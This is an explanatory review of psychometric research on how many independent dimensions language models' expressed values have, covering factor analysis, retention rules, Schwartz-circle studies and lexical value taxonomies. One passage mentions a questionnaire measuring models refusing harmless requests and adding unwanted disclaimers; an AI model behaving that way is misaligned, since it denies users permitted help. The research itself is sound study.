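# How many independent values do language models have? Factor structure and coherence of their expressed preferences

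## What it means to count the dimensions of a model's values

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text, and usually trained further to be a helpful assistant. When people ask it what matters in life, or which of two outcomes is better, its answers favour some things over others. Its *expressed values* are the priorities it shows in its answers, choices or writing, whatever causes them. To find out how many of these values can vary independently, researchers now apply the statistical methods psychologists use to work out whether many measured traits can be explained by a few underlying ones.

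Suppose a developer wants a model to match human values on k independent points and gets each point right with probability p. The chance of getting all of them right is p to the power k. If p is 0.99, that chance is 97% for 3 points and about 5% for 300. If the points were not independent, and the developer always got either all of them right or all of them wrong, the chance would be 99% for any k. The article *complexity of value* describes human value as having "a large number of independent ideal 'gears'". The essay "Value is Fragile", as summarized in *Rationality Reading Group*, warns of a dull or empty future whose designers got everything right except one thing.

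### Measuring values from outside

Most studies work from the text a model produces, and they use questionnaires, scored free text or forced choices.

A *value questionnaire* is a fixed set of statements to rate or rank, usually written to measure what people find important. Many studies use the theory of psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed ten basic values and arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, describe the circle by two axes. One runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation, hedonism) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition). The other runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (benevolence, or care for people close to oneself, and universalism,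 or care for all people and nature). They had ten models rate the 40 items in Schwartz's questionnaire, one of which describes a person who thinks everyone in the world should be treated equally.

For *scored free text*, the same ten models each answered 1,440 questions about situations in which two values conflict, such as security and self-direction in a government plan for total data surveillance to prevent terrorism. Another language model, GPT-4o, then scored each answer from 1 to 6 on how strongly it expressed a given value. Its scores agreed with human annotators' scores about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The resulting profiles differed from the questionnaire profiles. Relative to each model's own average, tradition and benevolence scored higher in the free text than in the questionnaire for all ten models, and conformity scored lower for nine. Any count of dimensions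 is therefore based on scores that depend partly on how the values were measured.

In a *forced choice*, the model must pick one of two options and cannot call them equal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because order can affect the answer, and converted the counts of each answer into probabilities.

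Some researchers mean more than this by "values". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, define them as the "latent and stable preference structure" that shows in a model's subjective judgments across many contexts. A study of expressed values may find evidence of such a structure, but it can't assume it from the start.

### Factors, components and eigenvalues

In a made-up example, a researcher has scores for several hundred models on ten values. The *correlation* between two values is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely their scores rise and fall together across the models. Ten values give 45 such correlations. If tradition, conformity and security all correlate strongly, one explanation is an unobserved variable that influences all three, perhaps a general preference for order. Statisticians call such a variable a *factor*, and a value's *loading* measures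 how strongly the value is related to it. According to Fischer and Karl's *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* (2019), loadings for standardised variables run from 0 (no relationship) to 1 or −1 (identical).

A *principal component* is a weighted mix of the measured scores that captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. Van der Eijk and Rose (2015) complain in *Risky Business* that applied researchers often confuse components with factors. Studies of language models use both principal component analysis, which only compresses the scores, and factor analysis, which assumes that the factors cause the answers.

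Each component has an *eigenvalue*, the amount of variance along it. Standardised variables have a variance of 1 each, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of variables (Del Giudice, 2020, *Effective Dimensionality*). Suppose ten variables give eigenvalues of 4, 2 and 1.2, followed by seven of 0.4. The first component accounts for 40% of the variance, the first two for 60% and the first three for 72%. The remaining seven account for 4% each.

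A researcher could fairly report three main dimensions here, but two models with the same position on those three can still differ on any of the other seven of the ten. Some of the seven may be measurement noise. Others may be real, and variance is a poor guide to their importance, because models may hardly differ along a direction where a difference would matter a great deal.

Researchers must decide how many components or factors to keep, and different rules give different answers. The usual rule is to keep those with eigenvalues above 1, which gives three in the example. According to *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, the reasoning is that a factor should explain at least as much variance as a single item. Van der Eijk and Rose write that methodologists almost unanimously reject this rule, but applied researchers use it more than any other, partly because it is the default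 in popular software. They simulated 2,400 sets of survey answers, each with exactly one underlying dimension, and found that the rule was very prone to indicating more than one.

Better rules also leave room for argument. In a *scree test*, the researcher plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and stops where the curve flattens. In the example, a researcher judging by eye would stop after the third value, but a numerical version that finds the sharpest bend would stop after the first. *Parallel analysis* keeps only the eigenvalues that exceed those from random data with the same number of rows and columns. It does well in comparisons of methods, but its result depends on sample size. With fifty models instead of several hundred, random data would also produce a third eigenvalue of roughly 1.2, and the third component would be in doubt.

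The number of factors a study reports can depend heavily on how the researcher decides which to keep. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 240 rating statements about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Twenty-five models rated each statement 30 times. Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors. Contreras attributed the extra factors to small artefacts of method, compared solutions with five to nine factors, and kept five.

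An *effective dimension* avoids the yes-or-no cut by summarising all the eigenvalues in one number. A popular version is the *participation ratio*, the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. For the example:

(4 + 2 + 1.2 + 7 × 0.4)² / (4² + 2² + 1.2² + 7 × 0.4²) = 100 / 22.56 ≈ 4.4

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly D. Adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes the ratio but raises a strict count of nonzero eigenvalues by one. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) call the ratio a "soft count" for this reason in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*.

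The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so large ones dominate it. For general use, Del Giudice recommends an index based on Shannon entropy (a measure of how evenly a total is spread out), which gives large eigenvalues less weight. This index is about 6.3 for the same ten eigenvalues. Del Giudice found a similar gap in data from 617,180 American respondents to a personality questionnaire with 30 narrow traits grouped under five broad ones, where the participation ratio was 10.8 and the entropy index was 17.5. Neither index counts the directions present or separates signal from noise. Both also tend to be too low in small samples, which is a real concern with only a few dozen language models.

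All of this is *exploratory* analysis, in which the researcher has no fixed idea of which variables go together. In a *confirmatory* factor analysis, the researcher states beforehand which variables belong to which factor, then checks how well the implied correlations match the observed ones. One common measure of fit compares the proposed model with one in which no variables are related, and Fischer and Karl give 0.95 as the mark of a good fit. The five factors that Contreras found were nearly the same in both halves of the data, but they scored 0.53 in the strict confirmatory test, which means they describe the full pattern of correlations poorly. Poor fit doesn't prove that dimensions are missing, because van der Eijk and Rose found that standard tests rejected a one-factor model for the great majority of their one-dimensional data sets.

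### Three counts that are easy to confuse

Every one of these methods starts from a table of scores, and a lot depends on what the rows of the table are.

If each row is a different model, the analysis counts the ways in which models differ. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, emotion and other matters, and reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, the next two 12.0% and 6.8%, and the first five together 74.0%. Those percentages imply a participation ratio of about 4. A value that all 50 models hold equally strongly has no variance, so the analysis doesn't count it, however much it shapes what each of them writes. The number of models also limits the count. The average scores of 25 models, for example, can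 differ in at most 24 directions, however many questions they answer.

If each row is another answer from the same model, the analysis counts the ways one model's answers vary between runs or prompts. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 12 models rank 140 moral statements by priority, ten times at each of two temperatures. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B gave the same ranking every time, so their run-to-run variation had no dimensions. The researchers call these cases "degenerate" because their geometric comparison needs some variation. At the other extreme, GPT-5.1's rankings correlated at only 0.47 on average, even at temperature 0, and when the researchers reworded the prompt, the old and new average rankings correlated at 0.10.

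Zhang, Chen and colleagues treat this spread as part of a model's values. They ran 150,000 queries on each of 106 models and represented each model as a cloud of answers instead of a single point. For 11 of 21 representative models, the answers varied less than those of any national group in a worldwide survey of about 95,000 people.

Differences between individuals often have a different structure from variation within one individual, though the two sometimes match. In an example from *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, height and weight go together both across people and in a single growing child. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, tested 101 young adults on nine mental tasks on about 100 days each. The general factor that dominates differences in ability between people was much less prominent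 in each person's day-to-day variation. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* reports a similar split for fear and avoidance, which were positively correlated across people but unrelated within some individuals and negatively correlated within a few.

Differences between models can have a different structure from differences between runs of one model, partly because some causes operate at only one level. Gene variants differ between people but stay fixed within a person, and training data presumably differs between models but stays fixed across runs of the same model. A table that mixes models and runs will therefore mix the two structures. Contreras first analyzed such a table, then checked for this problem by repeating the analysis with one average row per model. The five factors hardly changed, so they do describe differences between models.

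The number of figures needed to specify one model's values is a separate count, and it requires only one model and one run. The Qwen models that never changed their ranking still put 140 statements in a definite order. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility function to each model's choices, assigning higher numbers to preferred outcomes. They used 500 outcomes and gave each its own mean and variance, which makes 1,000 numbers per model, or 998 because the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary.

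Perhaps not all of those numbers can vary independently. If a simple formula generated them, say from lives saved and money gained, a handful of numbers would be enough to determine them all. The total also depends on how many outcomes the researcher lists. The argument about p and k is about the number of *degrees of freedom*, meaning the things about a model's values that could be different while everything else about them stayed the same. That number could be anywhere from a handful to the full total.

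If fifty models never varied between runs, assigned the same utilities to 499 outcomes and disagreed about one, they would differ from each other along one dimension and no model would vary along any. A full description of each might still take hundreds of numbers, and a developer training a fifty-first model could get any of the 499 shared utilities wrong. Real models might not be like that, and researchers can test whether few factors come with few degrees of freedom by changing one value and measuring what happens to the rest. *Coherence*, the degree to which a model's choices fit one utility function without cycles or contradictions, does not determine any of these three counts, since a model can rank 500 outcomes with perfect consistency whether the ranking follows a single rule or 500 unrelated preferences.

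## Value questionnaires written for humans

Psychologists who study values usually give a questionnaire once to each of several hundred people and look at which answers correlate across people. A language model can fill in the same questionnaire thousands of times, so a researcher has to decide what counts as a separate respondent before computing any correlation.

The respondents can be different models or repeated runs of one model. Researchers also commonly keep the model fixed and change the prompt, for instance by telling it to answer as a person of a given age, job and hobby. The correlations then describe the characters the model can play, which may have little to do with how it answers without an assigned character.

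Studies also differ in how they present the items. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, put all 57 statements of a questionnaire into one prompt and asked only for the ratings. Plisiecki and colleagues sent each item in a separate request so that a model's earlier answers could not influence its later ones.

### Looking for the Schwartz circle

The Schwartz circle predicts that, across people, neighbouring values will correlate positively and opposite values negatively. For example, people who care a lot about self-direction tend to care about stimulation too, and less about conformity. Researchers have found this pattern in hundreds of human samples.

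Rozen and colleagues tested whether models' answers follow it. Their questionnaire measures the 19 values of Schwartz's refined theory with three statements each. Each statement describes a person, such as one who finds it important to take care of the people they are close to, and the respondent rates from 1 to 6 how much they are like that person. Six models completed the questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts, at two temperatures. The basic prompt contained only the instructions. The other four also gave the model a character to answer as, defined by a name, a set of demographic details, a short biography that the model had written itself, or a single value. In the last version, called the "value anchor", the model had to answer as a person who is, for example, "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution".

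For every model and prompt, the researchers computed the correlations between the 19 values across the runs. They then used multidimensional scaling, a method that places each value as a point on a flat map so that strongly correlated values lie close together. They made the same kind of map from the answers of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, rotated and shifted the model's map to fit the human one as well as possible, and added up the squared distances that remained. These are the results at temperature 0.7, where lower numbers mean a closer match:

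| Model | Basic | Value anchor | Demographic | Biography | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Every model came close to the human circle with the value anchor, but none did with the basic prompt. For the two Gemma models, a name or some demographic details worked about as well as the anchor.

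The poor fit under the basic prompt doesn't show that the models' values conflict, because the answers hardly varied between runs and a correlation needs variation. At temperature 0, some of Gemma 2 27B's value scores never changed, which left their correlations undefined. GPT-4's average priorities under this prompt do look strange, though. It ranked obeying rules first, where people rank it 16th, and caring for close others 18th, where people rank it first. In many other combinations of model and prompt, the average ranking correlated with the human one at more than 0.8.

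The good fit under the value anchor has a simple source. Rozen and colleagues found that the anchored value got the highest score, its neighbours on the circle scored a little lower, and scores kept falling with distance, roughly along a sine curve for every model except Gemma 2 9B. Suppose that value j sits at angle θⱼ on the circle, and that a model anchored to value i gives it a score of cos(θᵢ − θⱼ). If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between values j and k across all the runs is

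cos(θⱼ − θₖ),

which is 1 for two values in the same place, 0 for values a quarter of a circle apart and −1 for opposites. The curve alone is therefore enough to generate a perfect circle with exactly two dimensions. Most of the variation in such a data set comes from the list of 19 anchors that the researchers supplied. The two dimensions describe what a model has learned about which values go together in people, and Rozen and colleagues themselves read the result as an implicit understanding of human value structures. It leaves open how many ways the model's own priorities could differ.

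### Treating each model as a respondent

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models without giving them characters to play. It used moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, which divides moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Kirgis gave 116 one-sentence scenarios to 21 models from six developers. Psychologists had already tested the scenarios on a representative sample of Americans. In one, a student violates fairness by copying a classmate's exam answers. The models rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 4. Kirgis averaged ten answers for most models, but for some could instead weight the three most likely answers by the probabilities the model gave them.

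A principal component analysis of the ratings produced a two-axis map, in which loyalty contributed most to the first axis and the second contrasted sanctity with fairness and liberty. Models from the same developer were close together on the map, and OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo formed a particularly clear cluster. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the average American and put less weight on loyalty and authority and more on care, fairness and liberty.

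The theory also predicts that loyalty, authority and sanctity will correlate with one another, and that care and fairness will correlate. Across the models, the first three were strongly correlated, but care and fairness were not. Care instead correlated strongly with sanctity and authority, perhaps because every developer trains its models to avoid anything toxic.

Kirgis's map has two axes because he chose to draw two, and he does not report how much of the variance they explain, so the map does not show that models' morals have two dimensions. His appendix also describes a table of 16 respondents and 100 questions, which doesn't match the 21 models and 116 scenarios in the main text. The clustering is another problem, because models from one developer probably share training data and methods, so the 21 models are not 21 independent cases. In the extreme case, where each developer's models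 were identical to one another, the table would have only six distinct rows and could show at most five components, however many things a developer might be able to change.

Plisiecki and colleagues had more data, from 50 models and 45 questionnaires, and they also investigated what their dominant component measures. It isn't specific to one trait, since 32 of the 45 questionnaire scores correlated with it at more than 0.5 in absolute value. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less on many items, and a score built from those items correlated with the component at 0.86. Human raters judged what each item was about without seeing any answers. Models high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life and less with socially desirable ones. So models seem to differ on these questionnaires partly in how readily they claim to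 have experiences. The raters' judgments explained only 22% of the variation between items, which leaves much of the component unexplained.

Developers did not cluster neatly here. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 on the component and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3, the lowest of all 50 models.

### Placing models among the world's respondents

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about religion, politics, the economy and society. Zhang, Chen and colleagues took 242 of its questions and put each to 106 models in 625 contexts, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. To score the answers on Schwartz's ten values, they marked each question +1, −1 or 0 for each value, depending on whether it counted for the value, against it or not at all. Each value's score is the sum of the answers with these signs. They scored the survey's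 roughly 95,000 human respondents on the same ten values.

Most models landed at or beyond the edge of the human range. The average distance between humans was 0.53, while the leading closed-source models lay 0.98 from the human average and the open-source ones 0.75. Even the gap between a model and the country most like it was usually larger than the largest gap between any two countries. About 92% of the squared gap came from a difference in average values, and the rest from a difference in how widely the answers spread. The researchers also identified five types of people. Nine of the 12 leading closed-source models were closest to the rarest type, which combines high stimulation, power and self-direction and covers about a tenth of respondents.

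According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), studies with Schwartz's own questionnaires tend to find that models favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security and reject power and achievement. This is nearly the reverse of the earlier profile. The studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that value scores depend a lot on how they are calculated from survey answers.

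The scoring also limits what the study can show about dimensions. It always yields ten numbers, however many dimensions underlie the answers. A question may also count towards several values at once. If agreeing that children should learn obedience counted +1 for conformity and −1 for self-direction, a single answer would push the two scores apart, and the scoring would produce part of the circle. Political scientists have long had doubts about the survey. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning by Alemán and Woods that its value scales lack *measurement invariance* outside rich democracies, meaning that the questions relate to the underlying values differently from country to country. A short version of Schwartz's questionnaire does better on this. If the survey's questions measure different things in different countries, there is little reason to assume that they measure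 the same thing in people and in models.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also wrote prompts meant to change a single value. One prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's power score from 0.44 to 0.85, while the other nine values changed little. The Schwartz circle predicts that a person who comes to care more about power will care less about universalism. Rozen and colleagues had found that anchoring a model to one value did shift related values in this way. The two studies used different prompts, and a prompt about power may simply tell a model how to answer the power questions. Still, the result suggests that a model's values don't have to move together as the circle predicts.

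### Ranking instead of rating

In a *Q-sort*, respondents sort all the statements into columns of fixed size, from highest to lowest priority, so they have to weigh the statements against each other instead of rating each one separately. Zheng and colleagues asked 35 people from 22 countries to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, with only eight statements allowed in each of the highest and lowest columns. They split the rankings from 12 models into columns of the same sizes, which gave 240 sorts across all runs.

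The study's three factors come from how the 35 people sorted the statements. The researchers correlated the people's sorts with each other, so each factor represents a group of people who sorted the statements similarly. Twenty-two people defined the viewpoint named Empathic Protection, eight defined Civic Decency, and five defined Liberty & Accountability. The factors hardly changed when the researchers left out any one person. The researchers worked out an ideal sort for each factor and used each statement's positions in the three ideal sorts as its coordinates.

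Zheng and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on each model's ten runs at one temperature and used each statement's loadings on the top three components as its coordinates. They kept three components to match the human solution, so they did not count the models' own factors. They then rotated each model's layout of statements to fit the human one and correlated the two. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match. Because the rotation maximizes the fit, even unrelated layouts would tend to score somewhat above zero. A second measure, which correlates the distances between statements and needs no rotation, ranged from −0.04 to 0.18.

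The human layout comes from disagreements between people, while the model's layout comes from differences between one model's repeated runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs at temperature 0 correlated with each other at 0.997, so its layout reflects a few small changes in ranking. Its low score of 0.07 means only that these changes don't resemble human disagreement. A model could rank the statements exactly as one of the human groups does and still score near zero. If it gave that same ranking every time, it would get no score at all, as happened in five of the 24 combinations of model and temperature.

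A model's average ranking is better evidence about its priorities. Zheng and colleagues compared this ranking with the three ideal human sorts and kept the best correlation for each model. The median was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so the models' priorities weren't much like any of the three viewpoints. This comparison applies only to one wording of the instructions, given how much GPT-5.1's ranking changed when the researchers rephrased them.

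### Priorities or word meaning?

A serious alternative explanation for any human-like structure in a model's answers is that some questionnaire statements are similar in meaning. Statements about tradition resemble statements about conformity, and neither has much in common with statements about seeking adventure. A system that gave similar answers to similar statements could reproduce much of the Schwartz circle without having any priorities.

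Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, showed how much the meaning of survey statements alone can reveal about value dimensions. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers computed embeddings for the 57 statements in the questionnaire that Rozen and colleagues used, without collecting answers from people or models. At first almost all the similarities between the embeddings were positive, since the statements share a format and a style. The researchers therefore subtracted the average embedding of all 57 statements from each one, and negative correlations appeared.

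Pellert and colleagues then compared the embedding similarities between the 19 values with the correlations in human answers. Over the 171 pairs of values, the two correlated at 0.74, so the embeddings accounted for 55% of the variance. A map made from the embeddings was roughly circular, and after rotation its two axes matched those of the human map at 0.88 and 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These figures come from the best of five embedding models. The questionnaire is also freely available online, so the network may have been trained on it and on discussions of Schwartz's theory. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because they gave the network no information about what they were looking for.

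The same finding holds for people. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) describes the *semantic theory of survey response*, which holds that the similarity of questions largely predicts how people's answers correlate. In the theory's original test, similarity explained between 60% and 86% of the variance in answers to a leadership questionnaire. One embedding model described in *semanticfa* (2026) predicted human correlations at 0.59 for pairs of single items and at 0.84 for pairs of whole scales. Few would conclude from this that people have no values. Language may group certain values together because people who hold one often hold the other. So answers that match word meaning may still reflect priorities, but the match makes the circle weak evidence for them.

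The meaning of the statements also can't fully explain a model's answers. Embeddings can show that tradition is close in meaning to conformity, but not whether a model ranks either above adventure. Two models might understand every statement the same way and still rank them in opposite orders.

The best evidence against the word-meaning explanation comes from models' internal activity. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected models' replies to 26,334 real user queries and sorted them by whether they expressed a given value. They then computed the average difference in internal activity between the two groups. Adding this difference to a model's activity while it filled in a Schwartz questionnaire raised its score for that value, including on translations into Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. Something that affects a model's ordinary writing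 therefore also affects its questionnaire answers, which would be surprising if the answers came only from matching one sentence with another. Han and colleagues also recovered the Schwartz pattern from the relations between these internal differences, but this is less persuasive because texts about tradition and texts about conformity also resemble each other.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by removing the effect of word meaning from the data. They would give the questionnaire to many models without assigning characters, compute the correlations between items across models, and subtract the correlations expected from the items' similarity in meaning. If the circle disappeared, word meaning would be enough to explain it. If some structure remained, held up when the items were paraphrased, and predicted the models' choices in a different task, priorities would be the better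 explanation. None of the questionnaire studies described above did this.

Statistical methods can reduce the effect of item wording on a questionnaire's estimated structure. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026), which concerns psychological symptoms scored from speech, simulated people whose speech carried no information about their symptoms. The estimated structure still correlated at 0.47 with the true one, purely because of the items' wording, and a statistical correction reduced this to 0.01. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) removed the effect of shared wording from the similarities between a questionnaire's items. The contrast between items that belong together and items that don't fell to 63% of its original size, so wording accounted for a good part of the structure but not all of it.

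Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl gave three recent models some of a person's answers to a survey about vehicles, asked them to predict the rest, and checked whether they did better than a simple program that copied the answer from the most similar question. All three did better in a survey on automated cars, but none clearly did in a survey on light electric vehicles when only a fifth of the answers were known. Only the data from the automated-car survey are public, so some of the models' advantage there may have come from memory. The experiment tested predictions about other people, but a similar baseline would be easy to add to a study of models' own values.

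### Where human questionnaires fail

Some people agree with almost any statement, and psychologists check for this *agreement bias* with reversed items. Someone who claims to be both meticulous and careless is probably not paying attention to the content. If models differ in how readily they agree, a factor analysis of raw ratings could produce one large factor unrelated to values. Rozen and colleagues guarded against this by subtracting each session's average rating when they ranked values, and a Q-sort avoids the problem because it has no agreement scale.

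The order and labelling of the answer options also affect what models answer. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 43 models in which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a preference for the option labelled "A", even when they shuffled the options. Once Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for order and labels, the models' survey answers looked close to random. *GYROval* also cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the same answer position up to 92% of the time. The order of the questions may matter less, since Rozen and colleagues found no significant difference when they presented the statements to the Llama models one at a time.

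The moral judgments that models express also vary with the language of the prompt. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on moral dilemmas in six languages. One data set compared the models' judgments with those of native speakers of each language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Low scores may partly reflect weaker command of a language. The stated reasons varied less than the verdicts. In the explanations of the one model analysed, Qwen3.5-27B, the most common reason was the best overall outcome in every language except Hindi, where it was duty. Farid and colleagues also gave the models a standard moral questionnaire but put the results in an appendix, because earlier work had found answers to such direct questions unreliable.

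Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible options and varied the topic and the role the model had to play. Eleven of the models also answered in Russian and at a second temperature. Scores shifted by more than a fifth of the scale, but the models mostly kept their rank order. This is somewhat reassuring for factor analysis, because correlations across models depend on their relative scores, not their absolute ones. For example, a change of language that moved every model's score by the same amount would not change the factors.

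That stability holds within a single kind of test. Didenko and colleagues also report a comparison between the 40-item Schwartz questionnaire and the same models' free-text responses to described situations. Across 14 models, the median correlation between a model's ranking of the values in the questionnaire and its ranking in the free text was 0.04. Factors found in questionnaire answers may therefore be quite different from factors found in what models write.

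## Value factors extracted from models' own writing

A factor analysis can only group the items in its questionnaire. Schwartz's questionnaires cover tradition, hedonism and power, which matter to people, but have no items on accuracy, neutrality or usefulness to the user. *Beyond Human Norms* (Biedma, Yi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model's output denies any interest in sanctity and lists accuracy, objectivity and respect instead. The factors psychologists have found in people may also not apply to models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites work by Peereboom and colleagues in which models' answers to personality questionnaires fit the human factors poorly.

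Self-reports may also be misleading. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, gave questionnaires to 17 models and correlated the ten Schwartz values across them. Almost all the correlations were positive, even between values that should conflict, probably because some models give high ratings to everything. Centering the scores did not produce the expected pattern. The questionnaire scores predicted which of two models was safer with 56.7% accuracy, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Scores taken from the models' free text reached 85.6%.

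In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to rate their own kindness from 1 to 7. Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score and Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest score of the eight. When the models judged one another's responses for kindness, Claude came third and Grok sixth.

### ValueLex

Biedma and colleagues developed ValueLex, a method for building a list of values from models' own words. They treated each combination of a model and its sampling settings as a respondent, which gave them 525 respondents from some 30 models, and asked each for the words that best describe its values. The answers contained 197 different value words. A factor analysis grouped words that tended to appear in the same answers into three dimensions, a number determined by the eigenvalues. GPT-4 named the dimensions Competence (accuracy, efficiency), Character (empathy, kindness) and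 Integrity (fairness, transparency), each with two subdivisions. Models not trained as assistants produced 564 different words and four dimensions close to Schwartz's, so the number of dimensions may depend on how developers train a model. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), a platform for comparing models' values, has since adopted the three dimensions.

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that changing a model's sampling settings barely changes its values, so the 525 respondents are much less varied than they look. They add that two words can appear in the same list even if the values they name are not correlated. A list of good qualities also involves no trade-offs, which may be why Biedma and colleagues found no conflict between their dimensions. Ye, Zhang and colleagues also object that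 the words include no close match for achievement, self-direction or hedonism, and that the co-occurrences mostly contradict the Schwartz circle. These two objections are weaker because they rely on a human theory to test a list meant to replace that theory.

### From free text to five factors

Ye, Zhang and colleagues based their own method on the *psycho-lexical hypothesis*, long used in personality research, which holds that people develop words for the differences they care about. Psychologists usually take these words from dictionaries, but Ye, Zhang and colleagues took them from text written by models, in five steps.

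1. They gathered existing collections of model responses and used a language model to break longer texts into short statements that each express a value, such as the belief that art should bring joy. This gave about 46,000 statements.
2. A second model named the values behind each statement. With the ValueLex words added, there were 1,183 different values.
3. They removed near-duplicates, keeping the more frequent of two similar values, and had 123 left.
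4. They generated one question for each value, phrased as a user asking for advice, and put all 123 questions to 693 "subjects". A subject is one of 33 models combined with one of 21 prompts. A third model scored the roughly 85,000 responses for all 123 values.
5. They ran a principal component analysis on the resulting table, which had 693 rows and 123 columns.

The scoring model in step 4 is ValueLlama, which Ye, Xie and colleagues made by training a small Llama model on value questionnaires and similar data. For each statement and value, ValueLlama estimates whether the statement is relevant to the value. If it is, the statement's score is the probability that it supports the value minus the probability that it opposes it. A subject's score for a value is the average over the subject's statements. On 200 test statements about values left out of its training, ValueLlama correctly identified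 relevance 90% of the time and support or opposition 91.5%.

Even with that accuracy, the correlations between values could be misleading. ValueLlama scores every value on the same responses, so one sentence about helping a colleague can raise the scores for teamwork, empathy and support together. Ye, Xie and colleagues also suggest that ValueLlama's scores fit Schwartz's theory so well partly because it learned in training which values go together. Similarity of meaning may therefore produce much of the structure here through the scoring model, as it could in questionnaire answers. Scoring empathy on half of the responses and teamwork on the other half would be a partial check. If the correlation fell sharply, shared sentences had caused much of it. Repeating the scoring with a differently trained model would help show whether the remaining correlation comes from ValueLlama's training.

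The analysis produced these five factors:

| Factor | Values kept | Sample loadings | Reliability (alpha) | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | 43 | equity 0.890, empathy 0.885 | 0.957 | 0.34 |
| Risk-Taking | 24 | challenge 0.812, stability −0.701 | 0.919 | 0.32 |
| Rule-Following | 15 | realism 0.708, order 0.694 | 0.842 | 0.26 |
| Self-Competence | 6 | confidence 0.601, impact 0.527 | 0.761 | 0.35 |
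| Rationality | 4 | objectivity 0.705, logic 0.618 | 0.722 | 0.39 |

*Cronbach's alpha* measures how consistently a group of scores rises and falls together, and psychologists usually want at least 0.7. For k standardised values with an average correlation of r, it equals

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Alpha therefore grows with the size of the group. The last column of the table gives r, calculated from the formula. The 43 values under Social Responsibility have an excellent alpha even though their average correlation is only about 0.34, slightly lower than that of the four values under Rationality.

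### Why five?

The scree plot bent at the fifth or sixth component, and Ye, Zhang and colleagues kept five because those five were reliable. They had also removed values that did not load clearly on one factor or that lowered reliability, leaving 92 of 123. All five factors pass the 0.7 reliability threshold partly because of this selection.

Removing unclear values is normal when designing a questionnaire, but it is a poor way to count independent values, because a sixth or seventh independent value would also belong to none of the five groups. The filter in step 3 has a similar effect. Removing near-synonyms may leave a narrow value with only one word in the table, and a single word can't form a reliable factor even if the value is independent. The method can therefore find broad themes but will miss most narrow ones.

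The five factors are not independent either. Social Responsibility, Rule-Following and Rationality correlate positively with one another and negatively with Risk-Taking. Pushing a model towards caution might therefore change several factors together.

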